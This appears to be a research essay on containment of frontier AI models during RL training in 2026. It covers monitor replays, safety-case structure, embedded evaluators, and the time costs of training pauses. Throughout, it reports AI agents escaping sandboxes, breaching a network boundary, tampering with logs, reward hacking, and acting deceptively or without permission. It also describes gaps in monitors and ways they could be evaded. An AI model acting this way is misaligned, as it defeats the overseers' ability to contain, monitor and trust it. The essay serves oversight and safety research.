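On 29 October, OpenAI published a test in which it replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors switched on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has appeared.

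The starting point of the replay is also unclear. OpenAI's timeline shows an outside connection at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first data leaked from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour after that connection would have given the company roughly three days' warning, so the figure of "more than 30 hours" is probably measured from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. In that case, either the replay left out the earlier connection or the monitors did not raise an alert about it.

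The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that OpenAI could have prevented the breach with monitoring it has since built. It is much weaker evidence about the next breach, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay tested a failure the company already knew about. New kinds of failure do occur. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions by a long-running model that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured.

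Live agents might react to a monitor by hiding what they are doing or working faster, which recorded agents cannot do. The records may also be incomplete. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs during the incident.

The calculation for planted flaws also works for test breaches. After a single successful replay, the monitors' chance of catching a breach in time could still be as low as 5%. A developer would need 29 successes in a row to show that the monitors catch at least 90% of breaches. Even this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of future breaches, and a replay of the most famous case is not a fair sample.

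Demonstrating a high catch rate would be worth the effort. If monitoring reliably stopped nine out of ten breaches before they did harm, the barrier could fail ten times as often for the same risk of harm. The run of one million episodes in the earlier example would then need 2.8 million clean trials instead of 28 million. The saving applies only to harms slow enough to stop, so a run that could reach valuable secrets would still need all 28 million.

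The September breach is better evidence than the replay because it was unplanned and the monitors caught it quickly. But a catch rate should also count the similar cases that the monitors under-rated, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to calculate one.

Engineers could produce better evidence by staging many kinds of breach, including some that the monitors' builders have never seen. It makes sense to do this without warning the staff on duty, and to measure the time until the run stops. If drills were timed only until the alert, what happened on 27 June and 20 September would both have counted as successes.

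## Making the case that a run may start

The person who approves a training run receives a boundary statement, reports of failed attacks, the times from a few drills, and perhaps a proof about one component. A *safety case* joins these different materials into one argument, so that a reader can see which claims must be true for the run to be safe enough and try to disprove them.

### The parts of a safety case

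Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for decisions about AI development, including training. In that paper, a system is "safe enough" if it poses no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable.

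A very small case could cover one line of the boundary statement for the invented program-repair run. The *claim* is that no agent can reach the internet through the package store. The *evidence* is that engineers tried to reach 500 outside addresses from the store and never connected. The *argument* is that an agent can't reach the internet through a store that has no outside connection. One of the *assumptions* is that the engineers tested the same store the run will use.

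A *defeater* is an objection that would make the argument fail if it were true. An engineer might find an open connection, which contradicts the claim outright. Someone might have changed the store's settings after the test, so that the evidence is about a different set-up. A subtler defeater is that all 500 attempts were ordinary web requests, but the store can also look up site addresses, and a lookup can itself carry data out. The claim would then be false even though every test result was correct. A good safety case lists such objections, includes answers where there are any, and marks the rest as open.

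### What carries over from reactors and aircraft

In Britain, a company needs a safety case to run a nuclear power station, and the regulator can refuse permission if the case doesn't convince it. The company lists the faults that could occur, such as a loss of cooling, and shows which protections deal with each. It also states the limits, such as those on temperature, within which the safety case applies.

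On the usual reading of aviation's certification rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show this by flying, because it would take about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of separate parts. If each of two independent control systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Showing that each system fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a fleet can accumulate.

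The method needs stable failure rates and parts that fail independently. A frontier model undermines both because it changes during training and may look for one weakness that defeats several barriers. Aircraft designers also know roughly what the wings can do before the first flight, whereas a training run is meant to produce abilities the model doesn't have yet. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for a similar reason. It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

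Flight software is a closer comparison. Aviation standards require stricter development and checking the worse a failure would be, but they don't require a figure for the software's failure rate. But programmers write flight software to stated requirements and can trace each part back to one, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers in a model. The older methods therefore suit the barriers around a model much better than the model itself, because engineers can list a barrier's parts and freeze its settings.

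Experience in older industries also shows that a safety case can fail when the people preparing it assume the answer. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of flying, and had left more than 40% of the hazards open. A developer that wants to start a run will be similarly tempted to look for reasons why the run may start.

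### OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models reached the internet during training. The guidelines are divided into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. The technical safeguards cover alignment, containment and monitoring.

The alignment part is mostly about preventing *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in an unintended way. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises developers to clean up the training data, with agents and by hand, and to adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders also shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

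For containment, OpenAI advises continuing to attack the boundary and the services around it, and investing heavily in sandboxes and the research infrastructure that hosts them. It also recommends tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, such as storage that accepts each record only once. Storing transcripts doesn't contain anything, but investigators need a record that the agents couldn't edit.

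For monitoring, OpenAI wants a live system with high *recall*, meaning it catches nearly all misaligned actions, though probably with more false alarms. A priority alert should page someone and pause the run automatically.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review the safety case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to build it well but perhaps also a reason not to look for defeaters. The report also recommends that if a misaligned model has produced training data or graded another model's work, the developer should be able to trace those uses and undo their effects, which can outlast the run.

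thezvi notes that the guidelines also ask for written dissents in the form of *pre-mortems*, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. That is a sensible answer to the Nimrod problem, provided that the dissenters don't depend on the run's success. The blogger would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and would count an attempted breach as an incident even when a barrier stopped it. The second suggestion matters for a safety case, because nobody can estimate how much a barrier has to withstand without counting the blocked attempts.

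thezvi doubts that the whole list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The doubt is fair even for today's models. A developer that followed every practice would have shown that it took care, but it would still need an argument that the boundary holds.

The guidelines cover only RL training. In November, OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it reaches the public. Each review assesses whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A developer can't reuse the training case unchanged at the next stage, because its strongest premise, that the model has no live internet access, may be false as soon as employees start using the model.

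OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own leaders, may review these decisions, and that a board committee oversees them. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

### A skeleton case

Suppose the developer of the program-repair run claims that the run's 20,000 episodes have less than a 1% chance of causing uncontained harm, meaning lasting damage to anything outside the operating boundary. Harm could come from an effect that the boundary permits, or from a forbidden effect that gets through the barriers and nobody stops in time. The numbers in this case are invented.

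| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The permitted effects cannot do lasting harm | A review by engineers who did not write the boundary statement | Nobody runs a patch outside a virtual machine |
| Model | At most 0.4% of episodes include a serious forbidden attempt | Disguised tests of the latest checkpoint, and a count of blocked attempts in a smaller run | The model behaves in training as it did in the tests |
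| Barriers | At most 1 forbidden attempt in 10,000 gets through | A proof for the hypervisor, and failed attacks by an assisted model | The package store has no outside connection |
| Response | Staff stop at least nine in ten breaches before lasting harm | Unannounced drills | The monitors can see the breach |
| Validity | The other claims stay true as the model improves | Tests of checkpoints, with a score that ends the approval | The model does not underperform on purpose |

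If the boundary and validity claims hold, the other three branches give the chance of harm:

$$20{,}000 \times 0.004 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.0008$$

This is 0.08%, comfortably below the limit.

If the package store can in fact download files from the internet, the claim about the barriers fails. The hypervisor's proof is still valid and the attacks on the virtual machines still failed, but neither concerns the store. The claim about the model still holds, because it covers only what the model tries to do, whether or not it succeeds.

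The response claim depends on what the monitors cover. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring at OpenAI. Probes check the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents go through the full transcript. All three monitor the model, so they might detect nothing unusual if the store made an outside connection in response to an ordinary-looking request. Engineers would need a separate monitor on the store's own traffic.

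Let one in ten of the 80 expected forbidden attempts get out through the store. If staff still stop nine in ten breaches, the chance of harm over the run is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.1)^{80} \approx 55\%$$

If the monitors can't see the store's traffic, it is above 99.9%.

Even a small doubt about the store therefore dominates the whole case. If engineers are 99% sure that it has no outside connection, the total risk is about

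$$0.99 \times 0.08\% + 0.01 \times 55\% \approx 0.63\%$$

and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the 1% doubt. If they are only 98% sure, the risk is about 1.2% and the run may not start. Thousands more clean trials on the virtual machines would hardly change either figure. Disconnecting the store, and having someone else check that it is disconnected, could remove most of the risk in a day.

The safety case for OpenAI's run of 20 September depended on the false assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. No lasting harm from the run has come to light, but this was partly luck, because the containment part of the argument had already failed.

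### Sorting evidence from weak to strong

Evidence for a barrier is weak if it would probably look the same when the barrier had a flaw. Suppose engineers consider it equally likely that a barrier does or doesn't have one particular flaw, about as hard to exploit as one of Irregular's easy tasks. Let *q* be the chance of seeing the same reassuring evidence despite the flaw, and assume that without the flaw the evidence would certainly be reassuring. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flaw is there is then

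$$\frac{q}{1+q}$$

| Evidence | *q* | Remaining chance of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement that the barrier is sound | Close to 100% | About 50% |
| A clean internal test with a model like Sol | 86% | 46% |
| A clean test with a more capable model, like Astra | 37% | 27% |
| A machine-checked proof that covers this kind of flaw and has a small trusted base | 2% (assumed) | 2% |
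| The same proof after an independent team has replicated the result | 0.4% (assumed) | 0.4% |

The developer's statement ranks last as evidence, even if the developer is honest. Anthropic believed its models were in a sandbox, but the test environment was open to the internet. A signed statement makes someone accountable, but it provides almost no information about the barrier.

The rows for Sol and Astra use their failure rates on Irregular's easy tasks. A second test with Sol, even a fully independent one, would lower the figure only from 46% to about 43%, far less than changing the attacker would.

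A proof is among the strongest evidence only for the flaws it covers. It can't show that the list of shared services is complete, for instance. The best evidence for that is a search by people who didn't write the list. Replication also has to go beyond rerunning the developer's proof checker, because a rerun would reproduce any mistake in the specification. The outside team should read the specification, check the proof's assumptions, and attack its own copy of the environment using methods it chooses.

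### What should permit a larger run, and what should forbid it

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used smaller runs to validate its safeguards while its largest planned RL run was on hold in August. This order is sensible because a smaller run on the same infrastructure tests the real network settings, staff and model behaviour. But it doesn't replace a test by a stronger attacker.

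A reasonable case would start with the outermost barrier. The developer would need a proof for the software that enforces it, where feasible, and an inspection of every connection that crosses it. An assisted attacker at least one generation ahead should then have found the flaws that engineers had planted, but failed to get out. A smaller run should have finished with every forbidden attempt counted and explained, and unannounced drills should have ended with the run stopped in time. Finally, an outside team should have reproduced the barrier results. This case would justify training only up to the attacker's level of ability.

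The run should not start if there has been an unexplained breach, however small the harm. When engineers know the cause of a breach, they can fix it and redo the branches of the case that it affected. If they don't know the cause, they can't tell which assumption failed, so every branch is in doubt. The run also shouldn't start if the model has hidden a breach or tampered with its monitors, because much of the evidence, including the checkpoint's attacks on its own sandbox, depends on the model not concealing what it finds.

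Milder deception is harder to judge. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to proceed without asking permission. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the release but hopes to start further RL runs from the same base model, which predates this training. Reusing the base model is defensible if the bad habits came from the RL run. To justify the next run, OpenAI would have to show that they did and explain what has changed in the practice tasks, because the same tasks would probably produce the same habits.

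### Embedded evaluators

Only people who work for OpenAI hold vetoes under its guidelines. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed an outside check in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked every frontier developer to admit *embedded evaluators*, a team of outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic committed to the plan at once, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

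By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access as roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, but excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

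OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that each gets the access its assessment needs, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Apollo's six-person team has four months to examine four claims about *subversion*, a model's covert work against its developer's intentions:

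- training did not reward it
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Splitting the question like this is useful because, if only the last claim fails, OpenAI knows that its monitoring needs work and that its confidence in the third claim was too high. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

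None of the four assignments ITPro describes is to attack the barriers. That omission is strange after the events of July, since outsiders can reproduce a test of a network more easily than a judgement about a model's intentions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside reviewers had already found gaps in OpenAI's safeguards during a pilot that ended in August. The company says it has fixed them, but the reviewers have not verified this.

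An evaluator checking a containment claim needs the network's live settings as well as its diagram, and a copy of the environment to attack. The evaluator should also see every alert, including those that staff dismissed, and be able to call a drill. The model's architecture matters much less, so Anthropic's restriction does little to hinder this check, though it may matter more for judging alignment.

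Earlier reviews relied more on what the developer chose to share. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and could judge whether the redactions were reasonable. An embedded evaluator can also look for things nobody thought to mention.

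Independence is a separate problem from access. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that, as of 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may redact confidential information but may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

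Money can compromise an evaluator too. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic wants evaluators with no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Non-profits with their own money are better placed to stay independent, such as METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

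Embedded evaluators, as Amodei described them, verify and report but don't approve runs. They can tell the company, and later the public, that a safety case is weak, but the company still decides whether to train. Apollo's assessment will take four months, so a ten-week run that started on the same day would finish well before it.

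## Measuring how much time containment takes

The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, all shorter than Apollo's four-month assessment. Containment was the only reason for some of the pauses, but not all.

### The delays of 2026

In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. By the end of November, there were enough cases to list in a table.

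| What stopped | When | Stated reason | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | From late July; many Astra jobs still idle on 18 August | Isolation of the machines | Containment |
| OpenAI: RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, between the July incident and 18 August | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring | Mostly containment |
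| OpenAI: the largest planned RL run | More than two weeks, until 28 August | Stricter security and more evidence of alignment | Mixed |
| OpenAI: RL, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A breach of the network boundary | Containment |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | The model did not meet safety standards | Alignment |
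| Anthropic: outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models | From the summer; no end date public on 31 August | Three breaches during evaluations | Containment |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes | Containment |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protection against theft, and alignment | Mixed |
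| Anthropic: general release of some new models | Still on hold at the end of November | Better detection of misuse | Misuse |

The hold on OpenAI's largest run has no public start date, but it can't have lasted more than about 40 days, because the company only began stopping its hacking evaluations on 19 July. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had held back certain larger runs for longer than the two weeks, and that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting.

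The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October. Together, the two pauses stopped RL on OpenAI's latest models for 25 of the 74 days between 19 July and 1 October, about a third of the time. The largest run could have been stopped for up to 51 days, if the September pause also affected it.

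The table is probably incomplete, because outsiders can count only the pauses that companies choose to announce. In mid-August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had already paused the evaluations and RL environments in the table, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most RL had resumed by then, but some environments were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools.

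### Which delays containment caused

The September halt is the clearest case. OpenAI stopped its most capable models because a network boundary had failed. It then had teams of agents attack the environment, fixed the flaws they found and restarted the models.

The two-week pause was also mostly for containment. OpenAI said at the time that it had used the pause to harden and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. On 1 September it added stronger alignment training to the list. OpenAI held its largest run for a more even mix of reasons, and it has not published enough to show how many weeks each one accounted for.

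凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet safety standards. Better barriers in the research cluster wouldn't have prevented this delay, because customers would have given the model access to their own systems. The delay was to the release of a model that already existed, so OpenAI could keep learning from it in the meantime.

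Anthropic had done something similar earlier in the year. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, cites Amodei's remark that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The four-month delay is longer than any in the table, but Anthropic held the model back because of what customers might do with its hacking ability.

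The pretraining delay is the hardest to classify. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had raised its standards for the next generation of models and needed time mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. He says that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) describes some of the work, including highly restricted computing clusters that make the weights harder to steal.

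Barriers that protect a model's weights from thieves can also help contain the model, because a cluster that stops a thief from copying the model out also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. But a developer would need protection against theft even if its model behaved perfectly.

A model also has no tools during pretraining, so there is little to contain. Engineers could build the barriers for the RL run while pretraining is under way, but they can't postpone protection against theft, because the weights become valuable during pretraining. Containment in the narrow sense therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the six weeks.

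It is also unclear whether the delay was real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

The best evidence of a delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month. It gave protection against theft as the reason, while the essay five weeks later gave alignment as well. Both accounts may be true, but the difference is another reason not to put a precise number on any single cause.

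### Costs that are not pauses

Monitoring uses computing power every day, even when no work stops. The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the estimated 20% overhead.

Suppose all of a developer's chips do monitored inference, and its stock of chips doubles every year. It would take a little over three months of growth to make up for a 20% overhead, so the developer would stay about that far behind where it would otherwise have been. The gap would widen only if the overhead rose. A real developer would lose less, because the estimate does not cover pretraining and much other computing.

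Staff time is harder to measure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and pretraining researchers worked on safeguards.

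Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* says this effort began in early April, and quotes Anthropic as saying that it took precedence over research where necessary. Mathur reports that in November the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. These changes may have displaced more research than some of the pauses did, although they don't count as pauses themselves.

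### A simple model of one generation

The overlap that decides whether barriers delay a single run also matters over a *generation*, the time from one frontier model to the next. Suppose a generation needs *C* weeks of capability work and *K* weeks of containment work. A share *s* of the containment work can't run alongside the capability work, for instance because training has to stop for it. (This *s* is not the slowdown in the earlier formula for a single run.) The generation then takes

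$$sK + \max(C,\ (1-s)K)$$

weeks. The table uses invented numbers, with *C* = 16 and *s* = 0.2.

| Containment work, *K* | Part that must run alone | Part that can run alongside | Length of the generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 0 | 0 | 16 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 2 | 8 | 18 weeks |
| 20 weeks | 4 | 16 | 20 weeks |
| 30 weeks | 6 | 24 | 30 weeks |

The 10 weeks of containment work add two weeks to the generation. One more week of it would add a fifth of a week, while one more week of capability work would add a full week.

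This reverses once the containment work that can run in parallel takes longer than the capability work, which here happens above *K* = 20. Containment is then the *binding limit*. The capability work finishes first, so each extra week of containment work makes the generation a week longer, and hiring more capability researchers doesn't shorten it.

The model offers one way to interpret the staff moves. Suppose a developer with 30 weeks of containment work transfers capability researchers to it, so that *K* falls to 22 and *C* rises to 18. The generation shortens from 30 weeks to 22.4. If *K* had been only 10 and the transfer had reduced it to 8, the generation would have lengthened from 18 weeks to 19.6. A developer that cared only about speed would therefore move researchers to security only if security was delaying development. Anthropic gives safety as its reason, so its staff moves don't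 prove that containment was its binding limit, but they are what one would expect if it was.

Containment can also become the binding limit without getting harder, if capability work speeds up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that METR found Anthropic improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If such help halved the capability work to 8 weeks and the containment work still took 10, the generation would take 10 weeks. Containment would then be the limit, and speeding up capability work further would not shorten the generation.

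### What six weeks are worth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, or about 1.6 to 1.7 points every six weeks.

METR's *time horizon* measures progress differently. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic put its doubling time at roughly four months, or 17.4 weeks, in June 2026. In six weeks it would grow by a factor of

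$$2^{6/17.4} \approx 1.27$$

so a model that could manage ten-hour tasks would give way to one that could manage tasks of nearly 13 hours. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, which makes this partly an extrapolation. By the same arithmetic, the 25 days that OpenAI lost are worth about one point on the index, or a factor of 1.15 in task length.

These figures assume that all progress stops, which no pause in 2026 came close to. Let *T* be the length of a pause, *w* the share of progress that depends on the paused work, and *r* the share of the loss that the developer makes up through what it does meanwhile. The real cost is then

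$$wT(1-r)$$

If half of all progress depends on the paused runs and the developer makes up 30% of the loss, a six-week pause sets progress back 2.1 weeks, or about 0.6 points. Both shares are guesses, but neither is likely to be 0% or 100%. OpenAI continued with smaller runs in August, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing too. A pause at one company would also lower Epoch's record by less than the full amount, because the best model from any developer sets the record.

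A pause slows development more when it also stops employees from using the models. The September halt covered internal use, so OpenAI's employees lost their most capable AI assistants for 11 days. According to Tech Trenches, METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI. If the same were true at OpenAI, working without AI would cut the pace from twice the old rate to about 1.2 times, a 40% drop, even in teams whose own projects never stopped. The actual slowdown was presumably smaller, because the halt applied only to the most capable models.

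A pretraining delay takes longer to affect customers. They may notice nothing for months, but everything Anthropic builds on the new base model starts at least six weeks later than planned.

### Whether containment set the pace in 2026

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also expects safety cases to slow its releases, IT之家 reports, and said its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom. The jobs that sat idle in mid-August are better evidence, because companies have a reason to stress such sacrifices. Those jobs could have started with more engineers to rebuild the environments, but not with more chips, so containment was the limit on that work in those weeks.

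Companies still released new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Zvi's *AI #195* lists new models from three companies in mid-November, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's delay, counts four frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It is a weak source for the exact count, but Google was clearly still releasing models while its two rivals talked about slowing down.

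Release dates are a limited guide to training progress, because releases lag behind training. A model released in November may have done most of its training before September. GPT-6.2 Astra was available within seven weeks of the October restart, so the halt didn't stop OpenAI's releases for long. We can't tell from this whether the model would have come out earlier without the halt.

METR's estimate is more informative, though it concerns only Anthropic. Tech Trenches reports that METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, when some RL environments were paused. They estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Containment evidently didn't prevent a large acceleration. It may have reduced it, but nobody can measure how much progress Anthropic would have made without containment, and the company redacted most of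 the evidence METR found most informative.

Chips and electricity limit training over longer periods. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to plan and build, whereas OpenAI restarted its largest run within about 40 days of the July incident. A pause wastes less computing capacity when chips are scarce, because the developer can give the paused run's chips to smaller runs or to paying customers. But chips that nobody can use until the barriers are ready are wasted, and some of OpenAI's chips may have been unusable for this reason in August.

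Containment therefore determined when particular runs could proceed at OpenAI, and probably at Anthropic. The evidence does not support the claim that it set the whole industry's speed of development in 2026. The pauses were too short and partial, and too much other work continued during them.

A count of lost weeks can also overstate how much time containment takes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's view that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not delaying for a fixed period. A developer that already had its barriers ready could meet that standard without any delay, so the delays of 2026 partly reflect how unprepared the developers were.

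### Whether the burden will grow

If much of the containment work was catching up, the next generation should need less, because OpenAI can reuse its offline world and network controls. In the model, if 20 of the 30 weeks of containment work did not have to be repeated, the next generation would take 18 weeks instead of 30.

The saving will last only if the barriers still hold as models get better at hacking. In February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and about seven months later, on 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical. Before that designation, it had tested Astra on 20 serious, recently publicized flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra exploited them at a much higher rate than Sol while writing far less, and discovered two unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser.

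AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a similar acceleration, with the newest models doing better on hacking tasks than the trend in earlier models predicted. If each generation needed 25% more containment work than the last, 10 weeks of work would grow to 24 after four generations, and containment would determine how fast development could go.

OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that safeguards improve along with capabilities. Some evidence already supports this. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considers typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Claude is also helping to write replacements for software that Anthropic used to get from outside. The fixes are encouraging, but they also show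 how many issues the systems had, and nobody knows how many remain.

Suppose models could do 24 of the 30 weeks of containment work five times as fast, while people did the other six weeks at the old speed. *K* would fall to 10.8 weeks, and the generation would shorten from 30 weeks to about 18. But the same models would presumably speed up capability work too. If they halved the time for capability work to 8 weeks, the generation would take 10.8 weeks, and containment would still be the limit. So even if OpenAI's expectation is correct, containment could still delay training unless models speed up containment work more than capability work.

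A new rule at Anthropic gives containment work a small head start. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety and security work is exempt, so security engineers get the new model two weeks before capability researchers do. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety or security, and that the CEO's essay mentions no outside check on the 14 days.

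Some containment work is also hard to speed up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it affected security, but had not released a new version. An AI developer that uses such a tool has to either wait for a release or patch and maintain its own copy. Someone also has to check the security work that models do, since a model could leave a flaw in place for its own use.

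Monitoring may also come to need more compute. Anthropic says that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking both become harder as models advance. One reason, which Business Today attributes to Brockman, is that models may do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning, which would leave monitors with less to read. If the overhead rose from 20% to 50%, the developer whose chips double every year would be about seven months behind instead of three.

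Faster progress also widens the gap between the model that attacks a barrier in tests and the model that the barrier has to contain. With 18 weeks between generations, a new model can handle tasks about twice as long as its predecessor could if the length of tasks models can handle doubles every four months, and more than four times as long if it doubles every two months. To make up for a gap of one generation at the faster rate, engineers would have to give the attacking model as large an advantage as they would now need for two.

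## Applying the same condition to every developer

A developer that waits until its barriers are ready bears all the disadvantages of the delay, and a rival that doesn't wait may overtake it. If the rival's model then causes harm, the harm affects other people as well as the rival.

### Why waiting alone is costly

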